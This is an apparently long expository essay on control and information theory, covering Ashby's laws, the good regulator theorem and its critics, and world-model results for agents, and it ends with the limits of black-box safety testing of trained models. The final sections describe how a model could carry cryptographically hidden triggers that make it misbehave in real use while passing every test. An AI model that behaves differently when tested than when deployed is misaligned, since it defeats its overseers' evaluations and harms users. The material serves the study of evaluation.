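Under the conditions of his table, an error-controlled regulator removes no variety. Suppose two disturbances led to the same outcome. The regulator responds only to the outcome, so it would make the same response to both. But the table's conditions don't allow one response to give the same outcome for two disturbances. Each disturbance must therefore lead to a different outcome. Informally, a perfectly constant temperature would contain no information about the flask, so the heater would have nothing to respond to.

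Thermostats work anyway because errors vary in size, and a small error can trigger the response that prevents a large one. Suppose a draught would cool the water by 10 degrees, and the heater provides 9 degrees of warming for each degree that the water is below its target. The water settles 1 degree below the target, where the heater offsets the other 9 degrees of cooling. If the heater instead provided 99 degrees of warming for each degree, the error would be only 0.1 degrees. The error cannot settle at zero, because the heater would then switch off. Draughts of different strengths still leave the water at different temperatures, as the proof requires, but those temperatures are now close enough together that all of them may be acceptable.

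Many controllers bring the error from a steady draught to exactly zero by adding up past errors and responding to the total, which stays constant when the current error is zero. Ashby's proof does not cover these controllers because it assumes that the response depends only on the current outcome. But the total contains information about the draught only because the water was too cold for a while, and a new draught will cause a new error.

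To do better, the regulator needs information that doesn't come from the error. A sensor on the door could turn up the heater before the draught reaches the water. Ashby's example is a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike, because it reacts to the cat's approach rather than to an injury.

### What a measurement is worth

Ashby's laws concern disturbances that a regulator answers one at a time. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much a controller can reduce the uncertainty about a system's state, and how much of the reduction depends on measurement. If $X$ is the state before the controller acts, $X'$ the state afterwards and $C$ the controller's reading, their bound is

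$$H(X) - H(X') \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C).$$

The first term on the right is the largest reduction that any single action can achieve without a measurement. The second is the information the measurement provides. Each bit of that information therefore lets the controller remove at most one additional bit beyond what the best open-loop action can remove.

Touchette and Lloyd later gave a proof that treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones:

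1. Once the controller has a reading $c$, its uncertainty about the state is $H(X \mid c)$. It now chooses an action just as an open-loop controller would if it started with that uncertainty, so the action can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$.
2. On average over all readings, at least $H(X \mid C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ therefore remains for someone who knows the reading.
3. Someone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain, so $H(X') \ge H(X \mid C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$.
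4. Subtracting both sides from $H(X)$ gives the bound, because $H(X) - H(X \mid C)$ is $I(X;C)$.

The main example is a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller may flip or leave alone. Without a measurement, the bit is as random after either action as before, so the controller removes 0 bits of uncertainty. With a perfect measurement, the controller flips every 1 to 0 and removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the final bit is 1 instead of 0 in 10% of cases. The controller has then removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty, the same amount of information that a reading of the faulty lamp gave.

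A reading can also contain information that is no use for control. Suppose the bit is already 0 nine times in ten, and the sensor is still wrong 10% of the time. A reading now provides 0.21 bits. When the sensor shows a 0, the controller should leave the bit alone. When it shows a 1, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so flipping it doesn't change the odds. Whether or not the controller flips the bit after a 1, the bit ends up as 1 one time in ten overall, the same as without the sensor.

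The bound also doesn't depend on whether the system ends up in the intended state. Suppose the aim is to set the bit to 0, but the sensor is always wrong. A controller that acts on its readings will always leave the bit at 1, and by this measure the control is perfect because the outcome is always the same. A check of a controller therefore has to test separately whether the outcome is predictable and whether it is the right one.

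In the 2000 paper, the open-loop term was simply the largest reduction that open-loop control can achieve, with no mention of where the system starts. The later paper specifies that it is the largest over all starting distributions, which matters. Imagine a dial with four positions and two buttons:

| Position before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After button A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| After button B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

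If all four positions are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits, and pressing either button blindly reduces it to 1.5 bits. Suppose a sensor provides 1 bit by showing whether the dial is in the lower or upper half. A controller that presses A for the lower half and B for the upper half always ends at position 1, removing all 2 bits. That is more than the 0.5 bits from a blind press plus the 1 bit from the sensor. If the dial could start only at 1 or 2, with equal probability, however, button A would remove 1 bit without a sensor. With this larger open-loop term, the bound is $1 + 1 = 2$ bits, which the controller reaches.

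A controller can also waste information by relying too much on a noisy sensor. Suppose a temperature varies around its target with a standard deviation (typical error) of 2 degrees, and the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree. Both follow a bell curve. If the controller corrects by the full measured deviation, the temperature ends up off target by the thermometer's error, so its standard deviation falls to 1 degree. This removes 1 bit of uncertainty, although the reading contains 1.16 bits. Touchette and Lloyd show that correcting by a fraction of the measured deviation, here four fifths, uses all of the information. The standard deviation then falls to 0.89 degrees.

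Their bound is closely related to Ashby's entropy law. Ashby adds a term $K$ for disturbances that the system absorbs unaided, which gives $H(E) \ge H(D) - K - I(D;R)$. If the disturbance is the system's starting state, this inequality has the same form as their later bound, with $K$ in place of the open-loop term. The later proof lets an engineer calculate the open-loop term from the available actions alone. Neither result requires the controller to contain a model of the system. The good regulator theorem addresses that requirement.

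### When errors grow by themselves

A controller needs a steady supply of information just to stabilize an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a fingertip, which falls faster the further it leans. The temperature of a water bath, by contrast, drifts back towards room temperature if nobody interferes.

Suppose a quantity drifts from its target, and the error grows eightfold at each step. The error initially lies somewhere in a range 1 centimetre wide, and the controller receives 2 bits from the sensor at each step. Two bits can identify one of four equal parts of the range, so the controller can narrow it to a quarter of a centimetre and correct for the middle of that part. By the next step, the range has grown to 2 centimetres, and after ten steps it is more than 10 metres wide. With 4 bits per step, the controller can narrow the range to a sixteenth of a centimetre, which grows back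 to only half a centimetre. For the range to shrink, the sensor's messages must divide it by more than 8 at each step, so they must carry more than $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

The *data-rate theorem* extends this to any linear system. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of its matrix $A$ are the factors by which different patterns of error grow or shrink at each step, and only those with a size above 1 matter:

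$$C_{\text{channel}} > \sum_i \max\{0, \log_2 |\lambda_i|\},$$

where $C_{\text{channel}}$ is the capacity of the channel from sensor to controller in bits per step. A system with factors of 8, 2 and 0.5 needs more than $3 + 1 + 0 = 4$ bits. One whose errors grow by 10% a step needs only about one bit every seven steps. In the terms of Touchette and Lloyd's bound, the open-loop "reduction" in the eightfold system is minus 3 bits, because the uncertainty grows by 3 bits at each step whatever a controller without measurements does.

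No controller can stabilise the system below this capacity, but more capacity is not always enough. Martins and Dahleh note in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* that extra capacity suffices for some channels if "stable" means that the error almost surely stays under control, but that it may not keep the average squared error finite. For example, if each message contains 100 bits and one message in ten is lost at random, the capacity is 90 bits per step, thirty times the minimum for the eightfold system. Each extra loss in a row multiplies the squared error by 64 but makes the run only ten times rarer, so longer runs contribute more to the average, which grows without limit. For such cases, engineers use a stricter measure called *anytime capacity*.

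The theorem concerns linear systems, but chaotic systems have a similar limit. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the *logistic map*, a rule that turns a number $x$ between 0 and 1 into $rx(1-x)$ at each step. For $r$ near 3.78, $x$ never settles, and small differences grow by an average factor of about 1.5 a step, or 0.59 bits. The controller could only adjust $r$ slightly when $x$ came close to a target. To keep $x$ within a window 0.01 wide, it therefore needed a sensor that located $x$ to within about 0.0066. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, a controller whose sensor rounded $x$ to a grid came close to this limit. With a sensor whose errors followed a bell curve, the same controller fell noticeably short of it, because it corrected by the full reading and so overcorrected, like the thermostat.

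### What spare capacity buys

A channel that just exceeds the minimum keeps the system stable, but new disturbances can still cause large errors. Suppose that in the eightfold system, after the controller has acted at each step, a random push changes the error by at most half a millimetre in either direction. The range of possible errors then behaves as follows.

| Bits per step | Range of possible errors |
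|---|---|
| 2 | More than doubles at each step |
| 3 | Widens by 1 mm at each step |
| 4 | Settles at 2 mm |
| 5 | Settles at 1.33 mm |
| 6 | Settles at 1.14 mm |

The controller fails with three bits and succeeds with four, and the sixth bit narrows the range by a fifth of a millimetre. No number of bits can bring the range below 1 millimetre, because the latest push always comes after the latest correction.

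Martins and Dahleh measure this kind of benefit by frequency. They consider a disturbance that adds random fluctuations, some slow and some fast, to the controller's commands. At each frequency $\omega$, the *sensitivity* $S(\omega)$ is the size of the fluctuations in the combined signal compared with the disturbance alone. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that the controller has cancelled half of the disturbance, and a sensitivity of 2 means that it has doubled it. They prove that

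$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\{0, -\log_2 S(\omega)\}\, d\omega \;\le\; C_{\text{channel}} - \sum_i \max\{0, \log_2 |\lambda_i|\}.$$

The left-hand side is the average attenuation in bits over all frequencies, with frequencies where the controller doesn't reduce the disturbance counted as zero. The right-hand side is the channel capacity left over after meeting the minimum for stability. With 1 spare bit, for example, a controller might reduce the disturbance to a quarter (2 bits) over half of the frequencies. To reduce it to an eighth (3 bits) over the same frequencies, it would need at least 1.5 spare bits.

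Linear feedback has a second limit, found by the engineer Hendrik Bode, that a bigger channel does not remove. If a system has no unstable patterns, the average of $\log_2 S$ over all frequencies is zero. A controller that reduces the disturbance to a quarter over half of the frequencies must therefore make it about four times larger, on average, over the other half. Engineers call this the *water-bed effect*, because pushing down in one place raises the surface elsewhere. In an unstable system, the average equals the sum in the data-rate theorem, which is 3 bits for the eightfold system. The same reduction over half of the frequencies would then require amplification averaging 8 bits, or a factor of 256, over the other half.

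Bode's limit arises because a controller cannot respond to a disturbance before it arrives, so the limit holds even with a perfect channel. A channel's limited capacity restricts the controller further. Martins and Dahleh allow any encoder and controller that use only past and present signals, but they assume a linear system, a Gaussian disturbance and, for the frequency version, statistics that do not change over time. A controller may still be useful despite the water-bed effect, because real disturbances are often concentrated at a few frequencies, and amplifying the others may do little harm.

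### How simple devices control complex systems

The law of requisite variety applies only to disturbances that would change the protected outcome. A household thermostat can regulate the temperature of a house containing more than $10^{27}$ molecules of air, even though it can only switch the heating on or off, because almost all arrangements of those molecules give the same temperature. The thermostat's possible responses also multiply over time. If it can switch once a minute, it has $2^{60}$ possible sequences of settings in an hour, which must be compared with the disturbances over that whole hour.

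The answer is correct, but the law places no limit on a controller until someone has specified the disturbances, the responses, the outcomes and which outcomes are acceptable. Ashby says that the goal must be given before anyone can discuss regulation, and that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a fact about how outcomes can be arranged in a table. Experiments are still needed to fill in the table. If people fill it in only after seeing the result, the law is empty, because no result could prove them wrong. They can explain a simple controller's success by saying that the disturbances had little variety, and its failure by saying that there were more disturbances than anyone had counted.

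Ashby came close to this mistake. He wrote that, by the law, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", though he added that the future would have to test the claim. No one can calculate such a figure from the law without listing what Hitler wanted to control and what would have disturbed it. A ruler who wants only to prevent elections needs far fewer responses than one who wants to set the price of every loaf of bread. The figure also depends on whether officials acting for him count as part of the regulator. The same questions arise when people apply the law to human oversight of AI.

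Another of Ashby's examples shows how to use the law properly. A press photographer expects twenty subjects that differ in distance and brightness, and wants every negative to be equally sharp and dense. If no setting gives the same result for any two subjects, the camera needs at least twenty settings. With ten settings, the photographer will get at least two kinds of negative, and can know this before taking a picture.

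If the calculation shows that a regulator has too little capacity, Ashby suggests accepting a wider range of outcomes, increasing its capacity, or looking for a *constraint*, meaning that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to. Ten components that can each be in two states appear to have 10 bits of variety, but if they always change together, they have only 1. A regulator with two responses might then be enough.

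A constraint has to be a fact about the disturbances, and a controller's good record is weak evidence that such a constraint exists. A thermostat may have kept a house at 20 degrees through five winters without a hard frost. Whether the house will stay warm in a hard frost depends on how much heat the boiler can produce and how much the walls lose, and an engineer can calculate both in advance.

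## Deciding whether a controller needs a model of the system

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims to prove that every successful controller must contain a model of what it controls, but the proof supports a narrower conclusion than the title. If the claim were true, a thermostat's record of keeping a house warm for five winters would be enough to show that it contained such a model, even to someone who could not inspect the boiler or the walls. Conant and Ashby wrote that designers could no longer treat model-making as optional, and that the brain, as the regulator of its owner's survival, has to model its environment.

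### What Conant and Ashby proved

A system is in some state $S$, and each state has a fixed probability. The regulator makes a response $R$, and the state and the response together determine the outcome $Z$. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if no other regulator gives the outcome a lower entropy. They prove that the simplest optimal regulators always give the same response to the same state.

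Suppose a house has three heating settings. A quarter of the days are frosty, half are mild and a quarter are warm. The table gives the indoor temperature in degrees.

| Heating | Frosty day | Mild day | Warm day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Low | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Full | 20 | 25 | 25 |

1. A regulator chooses "full" on frosty days and "low" on warm days. On mild days it tosses a coin between "off" and "low". The house is then at 20 degrees three days in four and at 15 degrees one day in four, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits.
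2. If the regulator chooses "low" on three mild days out of four, the entropy falls to 0.54 bits. If it always chooses "low" on mild days, the entropy is zero.
3. This happens because entropy is *concave*: mixing two different sets of outcome probabilities gives a higher entropy than the average of the two. Always choosing "off" on mild days would give 1 bit and always choosing "low" gives none. The average is 0.5 bits, and the coin toss gives 0.81. Since one of the unmixed choices always beats the mixture, an optimal regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes from the same state.
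4. On warm days "off" and "low" both give 20 degrees, so a coin toss between them does no harm. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that tosses it unnecessarily complex. Replacing the toss with a fixed choice leaves one response for each state.

Conant and Ashby's "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" acknowledges that an unnecessarily complex regulator can be just as successful without being a model, so by its own account the word "every" in the title is wrong.

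The theorem's use of the word "model" is a bigger problem. In the ordinary sense, a model of the house would let someone predict how the house behaves in new conditions, or at least work out the weather from the regulator's setting. If the regulator chooses "low" on both mild and warm days, its setting provides only 0.81 of the 1.5 bits needed to identify the weather. If it chooses "off" on warm days, its setting provides all 1.5 bits. Both regulators count as models under the theorem. Conant and Ashby summarize the theorem as requiring the regulator to be isomorphic with the system, but their proof requires only a function, which can assign the same setting to different weathers. Neither regulator needs information about how fast the walls lose heat, only a list of the setting for each of the three weathers.

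### Objections to the theorem

The theorem's best-known critics are John Baez, a mathematician, and John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI agents. Baez could not find a clear statement of the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) credit both critics with noticing that the theorem does not prove what the original paper's title claims.

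As with Touchette and Lloyd's bound, low entropy doesn't mean the outcome is good. Suppose the boiler has a fourth setting, which heats the house until a safety cut-out holds it at 35 degrees in any weather. A regulator that always chooses this setting has an outcome entropy of zero, like the one that keeps the house at 20. Conant and Ashby knew of other standards, such as whether the outcome belongs to a set of good ones. They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

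This objection is easy to meet by scoring each outcome and calling a regulator optimal if it has the highest average score. The average score of a mixture lies between the scores of the unmixed responses, so mixing never scores higher than the better of them. The simplest optimal regulator is again a function of the state, and it heats the house to 35 degrees only if the owner wants that.

The cut-out regulator also ignores the weather, an oddity that scoring doesn't resolve. A constant response is still a function of the state, so the theorem counts it as a model. In a house with thick enough walls, "low" might give 20 degrees every day, and a switch fixed at "low" would then count as a model of the weather.

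The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state. A device that simply repeats its observations would therefore count as a model without inferring anything. A household thermostat measures the room's temperature, not the weather, so the theorem can apply to it only if the room's present temperature counts as the state and its next temperature as the outcome.

### What a regulator has to remember

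Wentworth first replaced the assumption that the regulator sees the system's state. His regulator gets an observation $X$, such as a thermometer reading, which determines a *posterior*, the probability of each state given that observation. If ice on a puddle and frost on a car both mean a 90% chance of a frosty day, the same heating setting is best in both cases. Wentworth showed that if a regulator has the highest average score and no needless variation, its response is a function of the posterior.

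He wasn't sure whether this also held for entropy, because the cases then affect one another. If the house always ends up at 15 degrees after one reading and at 20 after another, the entropy is zero in each case but 1 bit overall when the readings are equally likely. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves that it does, even if chance also affects the outcome. Suppose a regulator responds differently to two observations with the same posterior, and this changes the probabilities of the outcomes. Because entropy is concave, using one of those responses for both observations would lower the entropy.

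The same work stresses that these theorems are *behavioural*. They describe how a regulator's responses depend on its inputs, and require only that its internal structure produce those responses. A regulator could calculate the posterior or look up each reading in a list that someone else had prepared. The lamp box behaves identically whether it contains relays or a drum, so a theorem that assumes only good behaviour cannot, even in principle, establish anything about the relays that is not also true of the drum.

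Wentworth's stronger theorem supports conclusions about the regulator's internal structure because it assumes part of that structure. The regulator observes $X$, stores a memory $M$ and loses access to $X$. Later it receives further information $Y$, which determines its task.

Suppose a caretaker learns in the evening whether the next day will be frosty, mild or warm. She writes herself a note and forgets everything else. In the morning she finds out whether her job is to set the heating, which should be full on frosty days and low otherwise, or to water the garden pots, which need it only on warm days. If she knew the job in advance, she could write just "full" or "low" for the heating, or "water" or "don't water" for the garden. Because she doesn't know, her note has to distinguish all three kinds of weather.

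The general condition is that for any two different posteriors, some later task has different best responses. An optimal regulator's memory must then differ whenever the posterior differs. If the memory also contains no unnecessary information, memories and posteriors correspond one to one. The caretaker's two jobs don't meet this condition if she is uncertain about the weather, because she could do both without recording exact probabilities. Adding bets would force her to record more detail. For example, if a bet is worth taking only when the chance of frost is above 75%, she would have to distinguish a posterior of 70% from one of 80%.

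Therefore, if a controller succeeds at a wide enough range of later tasks, and all its information about the past has to pass through its memory, an observer can infer what information the memory contains but not how it is encoded. A memory with room to spare might hold a photograph of the thermometer, which determines the posterior even if nobody has calculated it.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

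Virgo and colleagues still make a claim about every good regulator, but they change the meaning of "model". An observer first decides which combinations of controller state and environment state are acceptable. The controller is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combinations that the system never leaves once inside. The observer can then use this set to attribute beliefs to the controller. In each of its states, the controller "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with that controller state.

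Suppose a thermostat has two states, on and off. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then switches off if the room is at 21 degrees or above, switches on if it is at 19 or below, and otherwise stays as it was. If it starts on at 19 degrees, it repeats a cycle of four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

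The observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees and heats it for a minute can conclude that it is now at 20 or 21, and can tell which from the sensor. The thermostat switches off at 21 and stays on at 20, so the belief attributed to it still includes the actual temperature. For systems that change in discrete steps and without chance, Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute beliefs of this kind to a controller, according to which its goal is always met, exactly when the controller is a good regulator.

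Another observer could include "on at 18" and "off at 22", which also lead into the cycle, and would then attribute vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and say the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. They also accept that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" that the door is somewhere acceptable never changes.

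A controller's success guarantees only that someone could describe it as having beliefs, and nothing found inside the controller could rule that out. To find out whether the description is more useful for this controller than for a doorstop, an observer has to know how the controller's internal state changes in response to what it senses.

### Measuring a model by the length of programs

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, defines a model by shared information. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of a record $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. If $W$ is a program for the world and $R$ a program for the regulator, they share

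$$M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R)$$

bits, which is how much shorter a joint description is than two separate ones. The regulator contains a model of the world, in this sense, if $M$ is clearly above zero.

The observer records the system's output with the regulator on and with it off. The difference in complexity, $\Delta = K(\text{off}) - K(\text{on})$, measures how much the regulator simplifies the output. Ruffini gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, halving it for each extra bit, and proves that once the observer has these results, any particular pair of programs has a probability of at most

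$$C \times 2^{M(W:R) - \Delta},$$

where $C$ is a constant. If an indoor temperature record takes 1,000 bits to describe with the heating off and 100 bits with it on, $\Delta$ is 900. A pair that shares only 10 bits then has a probability of at most $C \times 2^{-890}$.

Ruffini concludes that a large $\Delta$ makes low shared information exponentially unlikely. This doesn't follow, because the bound applies to each pair separately and there can be an enormous number of pairs. A regulator that always chooses the boiler's cut-out setting might have a program of only 20 bits, so it cannot share much more than 20 bits with any world. Yet it replaces a record full of unpredictable weather with a constant 35 degrees. If the weather contributes 900 random bits, each sequence of weather is extremely improbable, but there are $2^{900}$ of them, and their probabilities can add up to a large share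 of the total.

$\Delta$ is also hard to measure in practice, because no algorithm can calculate $K$ for every record. Ruffini suggests using the sizes of compressed files, but these are only upper limits on $K$, and subtracting one upper limit from another doesn't give a limit on $\Delta$. According to Ruffini, the regulator only behaves as if it were minimising the complexity of the output, and need not calculate complexities or contain a planner.

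### The internal model principle

The *internal model principle*, a control engineering theorem that Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the mid-1970s, has much stricter assumptions and a stronger conclusion. It applies to linear systems whose rules do not change with time. The disturbances and targets must also follow a linear rule, such as "stay constant", "grow steadily" or "oscillate at this frequency". Any controller that brings the error to exactly zero in the long run, and still does so if the properties of the controlled system change slightly, must contain a copy of the rule that generates the disturbances and targets.

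For a steady draught, a running total of past errors is such a copy, because both stay constant without any input.

Now suppose the draught gets stronger by 1 degree every hour, and the controller adds half of the current error to its heating each hour. To keep up, the heating must also rise by 1 degree an hour, so the error settles at 2 degrees. To remove this error, the controller needs a second running total, which adds up the first. Its heating can then keep rising while the error is zero. To cancel a disturbance that oscillates, the controller needs a part that oscillates at the same frequency.

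*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) gives a general form of the principle, in which the internal model is both necessary and sufficient for any controller that already keeps the system stable. The model is necessary even if there are no disturbances and only the target changes.

The principle concerns the source of the disturbances, so the controller needs a copy of the rule the draught follows but not a model of the house. As Ruffini notes, an ordinary on-off thermostat has no such copy. The principle doesn't apply to it, because the room's temperature keeps moving up and down within a narrow band and the error never settles at zero.

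An observer also cannot use a real gauge to confirm that an error is exactly zero. A heater that keeps no running total of its error but responds strongly enough to the current error can still leave an error too small for a household thermometer to show. The principle is therefore more useful to a designer, who knows the equations, than to someone judging a sealed controller by its record.

Ruffini reports that the internal model principle has no complete equivalent for nonlinear systems. The available results need further conditions and usually hold only for a limited range of states. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) examines Hepburn and Wonham's later version of the principle and finds one of its assumptions hard to motivate.

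### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) rejects the good regulator theorem as evidence that a regulator has a model, because the theorem allows a regulator that responds the same way in every state. The paper considers an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. The agent sees the state fully and doesn't act at random. A goal may be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

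An observer can work out the environment's probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first move. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7, but the observer doesn't know this number. The observer sets a goal that the robot meets if it steps left and then at most $k$ of its next ten pushes open the door, or if it steps right and then more than $k$ of them do.

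- If $k$ is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, so the best first move is right.
- If $k$ is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 0.62, so the best first move is left.

The switch at 7 tells the observer that each push works about 70% of the time. For a true probability $p$, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{p}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

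If $\delta$ is 0.1, the error for the door is at most 0.10 when $n$ is 51 and at most 0.01 when $n$ is 5,001. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error limit is 0.02 when $n$ is 51, which is twice the probability. So a competent agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the environment's probabilities. In an experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agents learned to pursue longer goals, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, even though every agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

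*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. For agents that act partly at random, $\delta$ must be below one half, because otherwise the robot in the door example could qualify by tossing a fair coin for its first move. It would succeed half the time whatever the door does, which is always at least half of the best possible chance, and the observer would learn nothing from its choice.

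These theorems improve on Conant and Ashby's. A constant response fails the test, and so does a device that repeats its input, because the first move has to change at the right value of $k$. The probabilities the observer recovers also have to match the environment. But the observer still infers the model from behaviour. The robot could contain nothing about the door except ten stored answers, "right" for $k$ from 0 to 6 and "left" for 7 to 9. The observer would recover 0.7 from this list, although no part of the robot predicts what a push will do. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

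The theorems do set a minimum on how much information the agent contains. The observer calculated the door's probability from the agent's answers alone, so by the data processing inequality, whatever produced those answers must have contained at least as much information about the door as the observer recovered. The theorems don't determine where in the agent this information is or what form it takes.

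*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that, in families of tasks where an agent has to bet on the outcomes of its actions, the agent can do well on average only if its internal state is predictive. The proof assumes only good average performance, which is a weaker assumption than success at every goal. But two agents that always act alike perform equally well, so a proof that starts from performance can establish only what they have in common. It can show which past events an agent must be able to tell apart, but not how the agent stores that information.

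Cifuentes points out that the number of goals with $n$ subgoals grows like $2^{2^n}$, so when $n$ is large no physical memory could hold a separate answer for each. An agent that succeeds at all of them must use something more compact than a stored list. Like Wentworth's argument, this one depends on a limit to the agent's memory. It also requires success at far more goals than anyone could test. Richens and colleagues' proof needs only $n$ of these goals, few enough that an agent could have memorised the answers.

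## Testing a trained model from outside

Successful tests are also much of the evidence that developers offer when they release a trained model. Suppose a tester gives a model 10,000 prompts, chosen at random from the kind that users will send, and sees no failures. This result puts an upper limit on the model's failure rate, under assumptions that are hard to satisfy.

### What a clean record proves

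If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of uses, the chance that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000 uses, so a model with a million uses a day could still fail 300 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million clean tests.

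The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the model. If the failure rate were above 3 in 10,000, fewer than one tester in twenty would get results this good. The probability of a high failure rate after the tests also depends on its probability before them.

The bound is too low if the tests are not independent. If the 10,000 prompts consist of 100 questions with 100 wordings each, and the wording never changes the result, the tester has in effect run only 100 tests and the bound is 3%. The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester misses half of them at random, the bound doubles.

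Random tests are poor at finding a failure that needs a rare condition. If the condition occurs in one input in a million, the probability that 100,000 random tests include it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

So more than nine in ten testers would see no failures from a model that fails every time the condition occurs. Their rule-of-three bound of 3 in 100,000 still holds, because the true failure rate is far below it. But the bound would understate the failure rate in use if users meet the condition much more often than testers do.

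### A condition that is rare in tests and common in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) tries to calculate how wrong such testers can be. Not all of the proofs in this single-author preprint hold up. One of its examples is a self-driving car that had almost no test drives in snow, but whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

In the preprint's framework, a model behaves differently depending on a hidden yes-or-no condition. The bounds use these quantities:

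- $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of test inputs on which the condition holds.
- $\delta$ is the smallest share of real uses on which it holds.
- $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ are the average losses without and with the condition, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1, and $L$ is the difference between them.
- $m$ is the number of tests.

The evaluator wants to know the average loss in real use, $R = p\,\ell_1 + (1-p)\,\ell_0$, where $p$ is now the share of real uses in which the condition holds.

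A *passive* evaluator picks test inputs at random and sees nothing of real use. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless the condition holds. However the evaluator turns results into an estimate, the average error for at least one of the two models is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose snow occurs on one test drive in a million and on 10% of real trips, and the unsafe car crashes on every snowy trip and on no other. After 100,000 test drives, the bound is $0.025 \times 0.905 = 0.023$, or 2.3 percentage points. The reasoning takes three steps:

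1. With probability 90.5%, none of the test drives included snow, and the safe and unsafe cars produce the same record.
2. The evaluator must then give the same estimate for both, although one car crashes on 0% of trips and the other on 10%.
3. An estimate close to one figure is far from the other. The best compromise is 5%, which is wrong by 5 points either way.

This argument supports a bound twice as high as the published one, with $\delta L/2$ in place of $\delta L/4$. Both bounds shrink as the number of tests grows. After 3 million test drives, the published bound is only 0.12 points, because most evaluators would have encountered snow by then.

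Srivastava also assumes that when the condition holds, the safe and unsafe models never give the same output. The passive bound holds without this assumption, since any overlap would only make the two models harder to tell apart. It does depend on the models giving the same output whenever the condition doesn't hold. If the unsafe car also braked late on wet roads, ordinary tests might expose it. Most importantly, the bound depends on the evaluator having no access to real use. Someone who could run the car on 29 randomly chosen real trips would have a 95% chance of including at least one in snow.

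### Choosing each test in the light of earlier ones

An *adaptive* evaluator chooses each input after seeing the earlier results and may try any input at all. For this evaluator, Srivastava's bound is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

In the proof, the trigger inputs are chosen at random. Finding that one input is harmless therefore tells the evaluator nothing about any other, so every new test has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting a trigger, however cleverly the evaluator chose it.

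With the same figures as before, the bound is about 0.0000002, some 100,000 times smaller than the passive one, because the formula no longer contains $\delta$. Srivastava acknowledges that randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing. The theorem therefore concerns a failure that users meet about once in a million uses, and an adaptive evaluator who suspects snow can test the system by driving in it. The proof also assumes that real use covers far more inputs than the evaluator can try. If users only sent a thousand different inputs, an evaluator who tried them all would make no error. The assumption is reasonable for language models, which have an enormous number of possible prompts.

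Srivastava uses cryptography to get a large gap between testing and use against an adaptive evaluator. If suitable one-way functions exist, somebody could build a model that misbehaves only on inputs that take a secret to produce. The model could misbehave in every real use, yet no efficient tester without the secret could distinguish it from a safe one noticeably better than by guessing. This result holds only if the tester cannot run the model's internal check separately. It also concerns a model designed to hide its behaviour, and does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

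### What a look inside adds to the bounds

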